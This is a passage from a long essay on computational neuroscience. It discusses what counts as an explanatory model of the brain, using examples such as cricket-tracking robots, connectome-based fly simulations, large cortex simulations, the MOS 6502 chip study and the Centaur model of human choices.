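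If so, the two clocks are a misleading analogy, because telling the time is an easy task with many solutions. But it isn't clear that brains meet the conditions. Neurons in the cortex often overlap in what they respond to, so a brain may not be minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave that question for future work. Their second theorem also assumes more than equal performance. Two networks can both label a picture "chair" while one ranks "table" second and the other ranks "boat" second, and their last layers may then not align.

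Evidence from recent networks also challenges the principle. In 2014, networks that performed better also predicted IT responses better. Höfling and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that this relation no longer holds, and they suggest that the newest systems improve by finding solutions unlike the brain's. Yamins and Nayebi could answer that very large networks are not minimal. That would reconcile the theorems with the evidence, but it would also mean that good performance on a hard task does not by itself show that a network works like a brain.

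### Possible and actual explanations

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, use 3M++ to distinguish how-possibly explanations from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that actually produces a phenomenon. They hold that large language models offer how-possibly explanations. These models learn from up to trillions of words and word fragments, thousands of times more than a child hears, and Suzuki and Sugawara judge that they meet neither condition of 3M++. The models can still be useful to linguists. If one learns a grammatical pattern without a built-in rule for it, that is evidence against the claim that the pattern cannot be learned without such a rule.

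The networks that recognise objects also showed what is possible by performing the task. Some neuroscientists had suspected that a model of the visual pathway would need feedback connections, more complicated units or the exact timing of impulses. Cao and Yamins point out that a one-way series of simple units, using only firing rates, was enough for fast categorisation and for reasonable predictions of neural activity. The brain could still use feedback for the same task, and the visual cortex has many feedback connections.

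Performing the task is enough only for a how-possibly explanation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that if we fully understood how a system processes information, we should be able to engineer it. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that anyone who can engineer such a system understands the original. Evidence that the layers of the visual networks correspond to areas of the brain moves these models some way towards a how-actually explanation, but that evidence is mixed.

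3M++ does not require every explanatory model to be run. Running a model shows that it has kept enough detail to perform the task, but a model that nobody has run could also have kept enough. Cao and Yamins accept the textbook account of the synapse as mechanistic, although most of its predictions are not numerical. Models of object recognition do have to be run in practice, because nobody can work out by hand what a deep network will do with a new photograph.

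## Models that must do what the animal does

Brette argues that computational neuroscience should first explain how an animal does something it needs to do, such as how a barn owl catches a mouse in the dark, and only then explain what physiologists record from its brain. Brette also wants models of perception to include actions such as a macaque climbing a chair it sees, whereas a deep network's task ends when it labels a photograph "chair".

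Modellers of the owl's hearing naturally try to reproduce the recordings in a paper's results section. Brette points out that the introduction and methods also contain evidence, namely that the owl was healthy and could catch mice before the experiment. A model that reproduces every recording but could never guide an owl to a mouse fails to explain this ability, which is the most important fact about the owl.

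### Building a sound to learn what matters in it

Brette compares this with a method from acoustics called analysis and synthesis. A researcher analyses a recorded sound, for example by measuring its frequencies, and picks out the features that seem important. The researcher then builds a sound with only those features and listens to it. If it doesn't sound like the original, the analysis missed something. Researchers can make a convincing sound of a blow on a wooden plate in this way, by choosing resonant frequencies that suit the plate's size and making the sound die away as quickly as it does in wood.

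A piano note no longer sounds like a piano if you cut off the attack, the first moment of the note. This shows that the attack matters, but not what it contributes. Brette thinks that experiments on brain damage have the same limitation. They can show that an owl needs a certain part of its brain to catch mice, but somebody has to build a system that works to find out what the part does.

The synthesized sound has to sound like a piano, but its spectrum need not match a real piano's in every detail. A complete recording would match perfectly, but nobody would learn from it what makes a piano sound like a piano. Brette wants a model to be simple as well as to work. This standard also excludes the owl program, whose long table of sounds is much like a recording. Brette has the same doubt about simulations that copy every component of a brain.

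The comparison fails at the listening stage. Anyone can hear within a second whether a note sounds like a piano, but a model of part of the owl's brain produces nothing that a person could compare with catching a mouse. Modellers usually add a last step of their own to deal with this.

### The decoder

Goodman and Brette's 2010 model of sound localisation takes in two sound waves, one for each ear, and is supposed to give the direction of the source. But its simulated neurons produce a pattern of activity across a layer of cells. To get a direction, the modellers find the most active cell and look up the direction assigned to it. In a rival type of model, the modellers work out the direction from the balance between the total activity of two groups of cells.

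Both rules are decoders that the modeller supplies, and they describe nothing in the brain. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience (XXV)*, therefore calls such models hybrids of a neural model and an abstract one. Direction is a property of the mouse's position, so a layer of neurons can't output it. Models of movement have the same problem at the input, where the modeller turns a position in space into neural activity, and models of memory have it at both the input and the output.

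An invented layer of six cells shows why recordings can't distinguish between the two rules. Each cell responds most to one direction, and these directions range from 50 degrees left to 50 degrees right. The numbers are spike counts.

| | 50 left | 30 left | 10 left | 10 right | 30 right | 50 right | Share from the three right-hand cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound 10 degrees right | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 70% |
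| Sound 30 degrees right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| Sound 30 degrees right, with the "30 right" cell silenced | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 91% |

One physiologist could report that each cell prefers a direction, and another that the balance between left and right shifts steadily with direction. Both would be correct about the first two rows, where both decoders give the right answer. The decoders give different answers for the third row. An animal that turns towards the preferred direction of its most active cell should turn by 10 or 50 degrees, while one that uses the balance should turn by about 27. Somebody has to watch the animal turn to find out which happens.

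Researchers who think that neurons represent the world can answer that a decoder only stands in for later neurons that the modeller has not yet added. Some of Brette's critics suggested asking what the brain could decode from a group of neurons, rather than what an experimenter could. Brette (2019) replied in *Neural coding* that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, here an angle, and that the brain does not literally turn its activity into angles.

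Whether the stand-in is harmless depends on the question. Any decoder that can tell 10 degrees from 30 by reading a layer of cells shows that the layer carries enough information to do so. The same is true of decoders that name an object from activity in the visual cortex. But in an explanation of how the owl turns, the decoder replaces part of the mechanism, and the two rules would need different wiring between the cells and the neck.

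A decoder can also work on cells that the animal doesn't use for the task. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by the difference in loudness between the ears. For decades, physiologists studying the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, recorded cells whose firing rate varied steadily with this difference. They concluded that the cells subtract one loudness from the other and pass on the result. Brette cites a 2018 study by Franken and colleagues, which found that the physiologists had been recording the wrong cells. They had missed the cells that send signals to other areas because those cells fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side.

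### Modelling the turn

Brette proposes modeling the whole orienting movement, from the ears to the command that turns the head, including how the turn changes the sound at the ears. The model can then be judged by whether the head ends up facing the mouse, so nobody has to decode an angle.

The stretch reflex is a simple case. When something stretches a muscle, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. A modeller can show that the muscle, coupled to this circuit, settles at a stable length, and doesn't need to look for a code for "stretch" in the sensory neuron or a subtraction in the motor neuron to do so.

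Brette acknowledges that locating a sound takes more than this sort of feedback. A cat can direct its eyes towards a click that lasts only 100 microseconds. The click is over long before the eyes move, so the cat can't find it by turning until the sound is equally loud in both ears. Something in the cat has to preserve the effect of the click, and many neuroscientists would call that a representation of where the click came from. Brette accepts the word for a process that prepares the animal to act, but not for a value stored for some other part of the brain to read. Modellers on either side still have to build whatever connects the click to the eye movement.

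Brette requires a model to do what the animal does only when it models an ability such as perception, memory or movement. He puts models of oscillations or irregular firing in a separate category, "theoretical neuroscience". The requirement would be absurd as a rule for all of neuroscience, since a synapse on its own has no animal behaviour to reproduce, and it therefore doesn't apply to Hodgkin and Huxley's equations or the textbook account of the synapse.

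The retina is a harder case because it is part of seeing. Brette concedes that the optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so it can make sense to treat it as a communication channel and ask how efficiently the retina uses it. A model that answers this question can explain the signals in the optic nerve well, and it falls short only if someone offers it as an explanation of how the animal sees.

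### Why a working model need not make the brain a computer

Brette's book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) argues against the idea that the brain is a computer. This may seem odd, since Brette also asks for working models, and most of those run on computers.

In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, Brette defines a computer as something that a user can program, and asks who could program a brain. Evolution doesn't program it, because the genome contains no map of the brain's connections and natural selection works on random changes, without a goal. Learning changes the connections, but it follows particular biological rules, so it can't change them in just any way, and a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

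People who call the brain a computer often cite McCulloch and Pitts, who proved in 1943 that a network of simple on-off units can carry out any logical function. Brette replies that this is true only if somebody chooses the right strengths for the connections. Similarly, a pile of transistors isn't a computer just because somebody could wire it to compute anything. The modeller sets the connection strengths and keeps them fixed while the units switch on and off, but a brain's connections are themselves changing, and there is no user to set them.

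A computer program can simulate something that doesn't itself run a program. Brette's *Brains as Computers* (2022) gives the example of the planets, which obey laws of motion but don't carry out a series of operations. Similarly, a computer solves Hodgkin and Huxley's equations in small steps, but a nerve membrane doesn't work in steps. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, distinguishes using the computer as a source of ideas about how an animal works from using it only to find out what a hypothesis implies. Brette can reject the first use and demand the second without contradicting himself.

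The claim that brains aren't computers depends heavily on defining a computer as programmable. Marr's cash register can add even though, like the brain, it isn't programmable. Brette recognises that most of the debate is about whether the brain computes, and the argument about programming doesn't settle that question. The definition is also hard to apply to people. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person who follows the instructions for multiplication might literally be a computer, but the 2026 book denies that a person can be one.

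### A robot that walks to a cricket's song

A female cricket finds a mate by walking or flying towards a male's song, in complete darkness if necessary. The roboticist Barbara Webb and several colleagues spent years building robots that do the same on wheels. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe one with two microphones and four simulated neurons. (Phonotaxis is movement towards a sound.)

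A cricket's ears are on its front legs, so close together that a song is almost equally loud at both. An air tube joins them, so sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, a little later, from the other ear. The robot's microphones are 18 millimetres apart, and its circuit delays each one's signal by 53 microseconds before subtracting it from the other's.

The song has a pitch of 4,700 cycles a second, so the wave repeats every 213 microseconds. Sound from the left reaches the right microphone about 53 microseconds after the left one. On the left side of the circuit, the signal from the right is delayed by another 53 microseconds, which makes it half a cycle late, so subtracting it doubles the wave. On the right side, the delayed signal from the left is exactly in step with the direct one, and the two cancel. The robot gets a strong signal on the left and almost none on the right. A tone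 of twice the pitch would cancel on both sides, so the circuit also helps the robot ignore sounds of the wrong pitch.

Each side of the robot has an auditory neuron, based on a known cricket neuron, which fires sooner when the signal is stronger. It excites a motor neuron that turns the robot to that side, and it weakens the connection between the auditory and motor neurons on the other side. Whichever auditory neuron fires first therefore controls the turn. The connections weaken quickly with use and recover only during a gap in the sound, so only the start of each burst of song has much effect. The motor neuron usually fires only after several of these starts close together.

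If a song is too fast, the connections have no time to recover, and if it is too slow, the effect of one burst fades before the next arrives. Webb and Harrison played songs with a new burst every 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked those with intervals of 26 to 58 milliseconds and ignored the rest, much as crickets do. It has no separate step for recognising the song before locating it.

Biologists had several reasons to think crickets do have a separate recogniser. When a song comes from directly above and gives no direction to follow, a cricket still starts turning as if it were tracking something. If an experimenter adds a continuous tone from one side, the cricket turns away from the tone. It also goes to one of two singing males instead of getting stuck between them. The robot did all of this. It wandered under the overhead speaker because its two hearing circuits differed slightly.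 A simulation with two identical sides might not have shown this behaviour. The robot turned away from the tone because the tone filled in the gaps in the song on that side.

These results meant that a separate recogniser could not be inferred from the behaviour, though a cricket could still have one. The robot also gave a reason to interpret neural recordings with care. Physiologists had found "recognition neurons" in the cricket's brain, whose firing rate matched the cricket's preference for different songs. Webb (2001), in *View From the Boundary*, reports that the firing rates of neurons in the robot also matched its preferences, although they were a side effect that played no part in the behaviour. A decoder could have used those firing rates to predict which songs the robot would track.

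The feedback from movement to sensation mattered most when Webb and Harrison gave a larger robot a second reflex. Many insects turn with the scene when it rotates, which helps them keep a straight course. Biologists had suggested that crickets simply add this reflex to their turns towards sound. When the robot did so, every turn towards the speaker made the scene rotate, and the reflex turned the robot back. Switching the reflex off during turns towards the sound solved the problem. With the left motor set to run 20% faster than the right, the robot reached the speaker in five of ten trials without the reflex and in nearly all of ten with it.

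### Where real crickets differ

Webb and Reeve, in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*, quote Lord Kelvin on building mechanical models: "If I succeed in making one, I understand; otherwise I do not." The four-neuron robot is a good counterexample. It implies that a cricket hearing sounds from both sides should turn towards the one that starts slightly earlier, but crickets did not do this when biologists tested them.

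*A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis* (Webb and Scutt, 2000) had contained a warning sign. The robot behaved like a cricket in every test except the one in which the bursts of a song came from two directions. Later experiments showed that crickets in this situation steer back and forth, responding to each burst within about 50 milliseconds. That is too soon for them to have detected the rhythm, which takes at least two bursts. They even turn towards bursts with the wrong rhythm if these come in the middle of a normal song.

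Crickets therefore seem to have a fast reflex that turns them towards any sound, and a separate process that recognises the song and adjusts the reflex over several seconds. The first robot had managed without such a recogniser. PsyPost's *Neural circuit in the cricket brain detects the rhythm* reports that biologists at Cambridge have since traced a circuit in the cricket's brain that detects the song's rhythm. According to *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets*, the circuit combines a delay with a coincidence detector, the same two components that Jeffress proposed for locating sounds.

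Webb and Harrison claimed only that the evidence at the time did not require anything more complicated than their robot, and that further experiments on crickets would be needed to show whether crickets work the same way. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* is less careful, and explains how female crickets find males by describing a mechanism much like the robot's. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* argues that a modeller who knows something about an animal's real mechanism is at a disadvantage if they judge a model only by its behaviour.

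Webb and Reeve used the new findings to rebuild the circuit, with a fast path from the ears to the motors and a slower one that recognises the song and controls how strongly the fast path acts. The new robot reproduces most of what crickets do on a treadmill. When it moves freely across a room, it approaches the speaker in a smooth curve, whereas a cricket walks in nearly straight stretches, with pauses and sharp turns. The robot's wide turning circle may partly explain the difference, but Webb and Reeve also suggest that crickets may behave differently when their own movements change what they hear.

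## Whether a detailed simulation brings understanding

Webb's first cricket robot had only four simulated neurons, so its builders could find out why it turned away from a continuous tone. A model with millions of neurons might match an animal much more closely but leave its builders unable to explain its behavior. This difficulty is known as Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a business professor who published a computer simulation of a firm in 1963. John Dutton and William Starbuck argued in 1971 that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself.

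A perfect simulation of a barn owl's brain, with a variable for every ion channel, would meet the 3M requirement as fully as any model could. If it were given the pure tone that could have come from either side, and the simulated head turned the wrong way, the computer could print every step that led to the mistake. But somebody could read the whole printout without noticing that the tone is ambiguous.

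The simulation explains the mistake in the sense that it correctly accounts for everything that produced it, but in another sense nothing is an explanation until a person can grasp it. In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. By that test, people who have to run a model every time they want to know roughly what it will do don't understand it, however accurate it is.

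### Size, detail and behaviour

In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues published the Blue Brain Project's reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons of 207 types and some 37 million synapses. Nobody had measured most of those connections, so the team filled them in using rules based on the measured ones. The simulated tissue reproduced the results of several experiments, including the effect of calcium on synchrony, without being tuned to fit them. This is good evidence that the rules were roughly right.

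Markram had already won European support for a much larger project, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. One of its aims was to simulate a human brain. In July 2014, partly in response to a plan to remove research on cognition from the project's core, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticized the project as too narrow and likely to fail. A mediation committee backed many of the criticisms in 2015, and the project changed its management and put more of its effort into shared tools and data. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

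The project's failure to reach that goal doesn't show that a finished simulation would have explained nothing. Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued more directly against scale in a 2014 article, *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models*. They wanted large models to be closely tied to behaviour and to let modellers vary the amount of detail.

Two models from 2012 show why behaviour matters when judging a brain simulation. Researchers at IBM simulated 530 billion very simple neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has, but the simulation performed no task that a person performs, so a psychologist has no behaviour to compare with a person's. Eliasmith's Spaun has only 2.5 million neurons, but a psychologist can compare its mistakes with a person's. When it recalls a list of digits, it makes more mistakes in the middle of the list than at the ends, as people do.

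Varying the detail in a model shows which details matter. Eliasmith and colleagues later gave Spaun more realistic neurons, with branches and ion channels, and found that it did its tasks about as well as before. The extra detail was unnecessary for explaining how Spaun remembers a list. It became useful when they asked how a drug that blocks sodium channels would affect Spaun's behaviour, because the original neurons had no such channels. Varying the detail is better than copying everything or keeping everything simple, though it works only if the modeller can run both versions. Brette's doubt about copying every component applies mainly to projects that have no simpler version to compare.

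The largest detailed simulation of an animal's cortex so far appeared in November 2025. Researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with more than nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, so the computer has to track billions of voltages. Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

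The Allen Institute's announcement describes a new era in which understanding the brain "means, quite literally, being able to build one". Its video shows the simulated cortex at rest, and its experiments on Alzheimer's disease and the spread of seizures are mostly plans. Arkhipov was more careful, telling GeekWire that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate, and that this one lacks learning, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and detailed input from the senses. The team had established only that a computer could handle a simulation of that size.

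### A fly's brain from its wiring diagram

Biologists have mapped nearly all the connections in a fruit fly's brain from electron microscope images. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned this wiring diagram, or connectome, into a running model of 127,400 neurons.

All the neurons follow the same rule. A neuron's voltage starts at −52 millivolts, moves up or down when a neuron connected to it fires, and then gradually returns to its starting level. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The size of each change depends on how many synapses join the two neurons, and its direction depends on which transmitter the neuron that fired probably releases. The team took almost everything else from earlier work and had only one number left to choose, the effect of a single synapse.

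In a simulation of a fly's brain, researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only one simulation out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's particular wiring.

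They also activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and, using light, in live flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95%, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92, or 87%. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that the team tested, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding these 106, the figure was 84%.

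Another prediction shows how a model too big for people to follow can still lead to an explanation they can follow. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. JO-CE has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F has 78, so anyone reading the wiring diagram would expect both to excite it. In the model, only JO-CE excited it strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result.

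Shiu and colleagues looked for the reason in the model. They found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that receive signals from JO-F and pass them to aBN1. When they silenced these three, JO-F could activate aBN1. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly, so the explanation may be wrong, but it is easy to understand: JO-F excites both aBN1 and three neurons that inhibit aBN1. The team needed the simulation to find these three among more than 100,000 neurons, but a reader can see how they would work without running it.

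Some of the model's mistakes are just as easy to understand. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model doesn't predict this. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which helps to drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a fly, Phantom works by stopping the second neuron from inhibiting the third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so the second neuron isn't inhibiting the third and Phantom has no effect.

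The simplifications that make these mistakes easy to trace also limit what the model can predict. Shiu and colleagues did not expect its exact firing rates to be right. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, and the electrical properties of the neurons.

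### Giving the brain a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated fly's body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), contact with sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons steer the body for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, so the model is closed-loop, unlike Spaun.

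However, the connectome contributes little to the way this fly walks. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a real fly's brain down to its body. Eon used a handful and chose by hand how much each affects, for example, the speed of a turn. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, and it implies the model might help explain why a fly turns or stops, but not how it coordinates six legs. Eon calls the simulated visual system's activity "decorative" because it had so little effect on behaviour.

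Two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues responded with *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body, and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though a worm has no legs and its wiring doesn't explain how flies walk. So a simulated fly's ability to walk is not evidence that the brain model inside it is right.

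The sphinx may not exactly copy what Eon did. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts of its simulation, but Eon says it set the links between brain and body by hand. Either way, something other than the fly's connectome coordinates the legs. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now works at Eon, agreed that Eon's simulation was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

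Reviewers thought that *The digital sphinx* should have included its own test of a random network. One reviewer also doubted that the sphinx was meaningless, because worms crawl by rhythmic bending and the trained network might have picked up a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and turned it into steps. The same reviewer asked a question that is harder to answer: if the researchers had used a fly's brain and had not known that their model was bad, how could they have found out?

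Shuffling a model's wiring is one way to test whether its behavior depends on that wiring. When Shiu and colleagues did this, the model's response to sugar nearly always disappeared, so there is some reason to credit the connectome when Eon's fly extends its proboscis. The same test would be informative for newer models, such as the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gives a body controller exactly the wiring of an adult fly's brain. If the body walked equally well with scrambled wiring after the same training, we could learn nothing about the fly's wiring from the walking.

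By September 2026 hobbyists were posting videos of simulations based on a newer fly connectome playing video games. Mineault examined the demos with available code and found that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. In one demo, a simulated fly plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game. The demo's creator said the fly had learned a single track and didn't use its visual input much.

### A chip that engineers already understand

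Nobody can check the results of a method for analysing brains against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried common methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram, a running copy and as many recordings as they wanted, which is more than any brain simulation can offer.

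In 2014, Brown had imagined a similar study, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Jonas and Kording were more precise, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. All three games started without any one of 1,565 transistors, and none started without any one of another 1,560. The other 385 transistors were each needed by only one or two of the games. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs may just support a kind of addition that the other games don't use while starting. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor, as a neuroscientist might, would misdescribe what it does.

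The other methods gave results that looked like findings about brains. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were side effects of the computation. A statistical test of how regions influence one another found some true connections and missed others. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns did identify the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

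Engineering students learn more than this about the chip. They learn that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and does something simple, such as adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip), before fetching the next. They also learn that the adder is made of circuits that add single digits, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording conclude that with current methods, even unlimited data might not bring a real understanding of the brain.

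The study is strong evidence that someone can have a perfect running copy of a system without understanding it, but weaker evidence about what better experiments could achieve. Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while the games started, with nobody playing. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, which a custom program could make it do. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. A processor's behaviour depends on its program, so an engineer who understands every part of the chip still needs the game's code to explain why Donkey Kong throws barrels. A circuit that only ever controls a fly's proboscis may be easier to understand.

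The chip also counts against treating Bonini's paradox as a law. A list of its 3,510 transistors and their connections is complete, but hardly anyone could follow it. The account that students learn leaves out nearly all of that detail but is still correct, and engineers can check it against the list. This account exists because people designed the chip in those terms. Nobody designed the brain, so there may be no equally neat account of it.

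### Models that learn from recordings

Modellers can also train a network to predict recordings of neural activity, without using a wiring diagram. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published such a model of the mouse's visual cortex. They trained it on more than 900 minutes of activity from eight mice that were watching film clips. With a little data from a new mouse, it could predict the activity of that mouse's neurons too. It also predicted responses to kinds of video that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. They call it a foundation model, meaning a large model trained once on a great deal of data and then adapted to many uses.

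A much larger project began in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford University plan to scan roughly 100 people over five years, for about 14,000 hours in total, or 140 hours per person, and to train a model of the human brain on the results. The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful the model would be to science.

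Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in 2025, predicts people's choices rather than the activity of their neurons. They further trained a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

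Critics tested whether Centaur makes choices the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers gave it a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions in some of the experiments, for example by telling the model always to choose a particular option. A person would follow the new instructions, but in some tasks Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original ones. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers rather than on the task itself.

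These tests undermine any claim that Centaur models how the mind works. They matter less to a psychologist who wants to know how predictable people's choices are. If a theory predicts 60% of choices in an experiment and Centaur predicts 75%, the theory has missed something in the data.

### What accurate prediction costs

Chirimuuta argued in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021) that neuroscientists often have to give up understanding to get better predictions. In one of the paper's two case studies, researchers try to predict an animal's arm movements from activity in its motor cortex.

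A simple older method represents each neuron as an arrow pointing in the direction of movement for which it fires most. The more active the neuron, the longer the arrow, and the arrows add up to the predicted movement. If one neuron fires most for rightward movements, another fires most for upward ones, and both fire 20 impulses a second above their normal rates, the predicted movement is at 45 degrees. Anyone can see that this prediction will swing to the right if the second neuron fires less, so the method passes de Regt and Dieks's test. Artificial networks can predict arm movements more accurately, but nobody can look at the thousands of numbers in such a network and see how a quieter neuron would change the prediction.

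The older method describes neurons in the motor cortex as voting on the direction of a movement, which isn't literally true, and many of them also respond to force and speed. Chirimuuta accepts that the models that give people understanding are often false in ways like this, and thinks that understanding doesn't have to consist of literal truths. Someone who disagrees will say that the older method only makes scientists feel that they understand. The method predicts arm movements fairly well, which is evidence against this objection. But the feeling alone is worth little, as Hintzman's theory of visual illusions showed when nobody could make it work.

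Konrad Kording, one of the two scientists who studied the chip, and Timothy Lillicrap suggested in 2019 that people may be trying to understand the wrong part of a network. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to write a network that learns to recognise objects. These lines specify how the units connect, what counts as success and how the weights change after a mistake. Once trained, the network has millions of weights that no one can interpret. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn will be much easier to understand than the resulting connections.

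This reply works well for explaining why a network can recognise cats at all. It doesn't explain why the network mistook a cat-shaped picture with an elephant's skin for an elephant, since the same 100 lines could produce a network that gets it right after training on different pictures. The reply also suits the mammalian cortex better than a fly's brain. Mineault notes that the wiring of a fly's brain drives its functions and is much the same from one fly to the next, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The short rules behind a fly's brain would mostly be rules of growth, and nobody knows them well enough to write them down.

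Neuroscientists can also experiment on an opaque model. They can show a million pictures to a network that predicts the responses of a mouse's neurons, far more than they could show the mouse. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues used such a network to design the picture that should most excite each of many neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They then showed the pictures to the same mice, and the neurons responded more strongly to them than to the striped patterns that are the textbook stimulus for such neurons. Many of the pictures had sharp corners or looked like pieces of a chessboard.

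The foundation model of mouse vision has helped to answer a question about how neurons connect. Researchers used it to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds, and compared both with a map of the synapses in one mouse. Among neurons close enough to connect, those that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected, while responding to the same place made little further difference. This rule is simple to understand, and the evidence for it includes synapses that the researchers could see under a microscope.

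Binz and colleagues used Centaur in much the same way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after reading several experts' ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple psychological theory did not, and revised the theory to account for them. In the revised theory, people combine counting the favourable ratings with following the best expert. It predicted choices about as well as Centaur did, so in this experiment psychologists could get the better predictions without giving up understanding.

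## Whether the program is the theory

Newell and Simon conceded that many details of their program probably had no counterpart in people, and every program has such details. The equation for a resting nerve cell's voltage has no time step, but a program that runs it needs one. Suppose the voltage starts 20 millivolts above rest and the time constant τ is 10 milliseconds. With one-millisecond steps, the voltage drifts back much as it should. With 25-millisecond steps, each step multiplies the distance from rest by −1.5, so the voltage jumps to 30 millivolts below rest, then 45 above, then 67.5 below. Both programs use the same equation, so the swings come entirely from the step size.

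A modeller also has to choose starting values, a rule for breaking ties, and a seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. Cooper and Guest (2014), in *Implementations are not specifications*, warned against confusing these choices with the theory. Replying to a manifesto that urged modellers to make their programs easier for others to use, they agreed that scientists should share models freely but pointed out that a program usually contains assumptions about implementation as well as a theory. *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) likewise treats the theory as only one part of the program, and adds that the boundary between the theory and the rest stays unclear unless somebody writes down a separate design.

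### A result that depended on the training list

Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues built a network that stores knowledge about animals and artefacts, to explain a difference between two groups of patients. People with brain damage from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection, typically have more trouble naming living things than artefacts. People with semantic dementia usually have trouble with both. When the modellers cut some of the network's connections, it got worse at naming both kinds of thing, but when they added random noise to the connection strengths, it had more trouble with animals than with artefacts. They proposed that the two diseases damage the same system in different ways.

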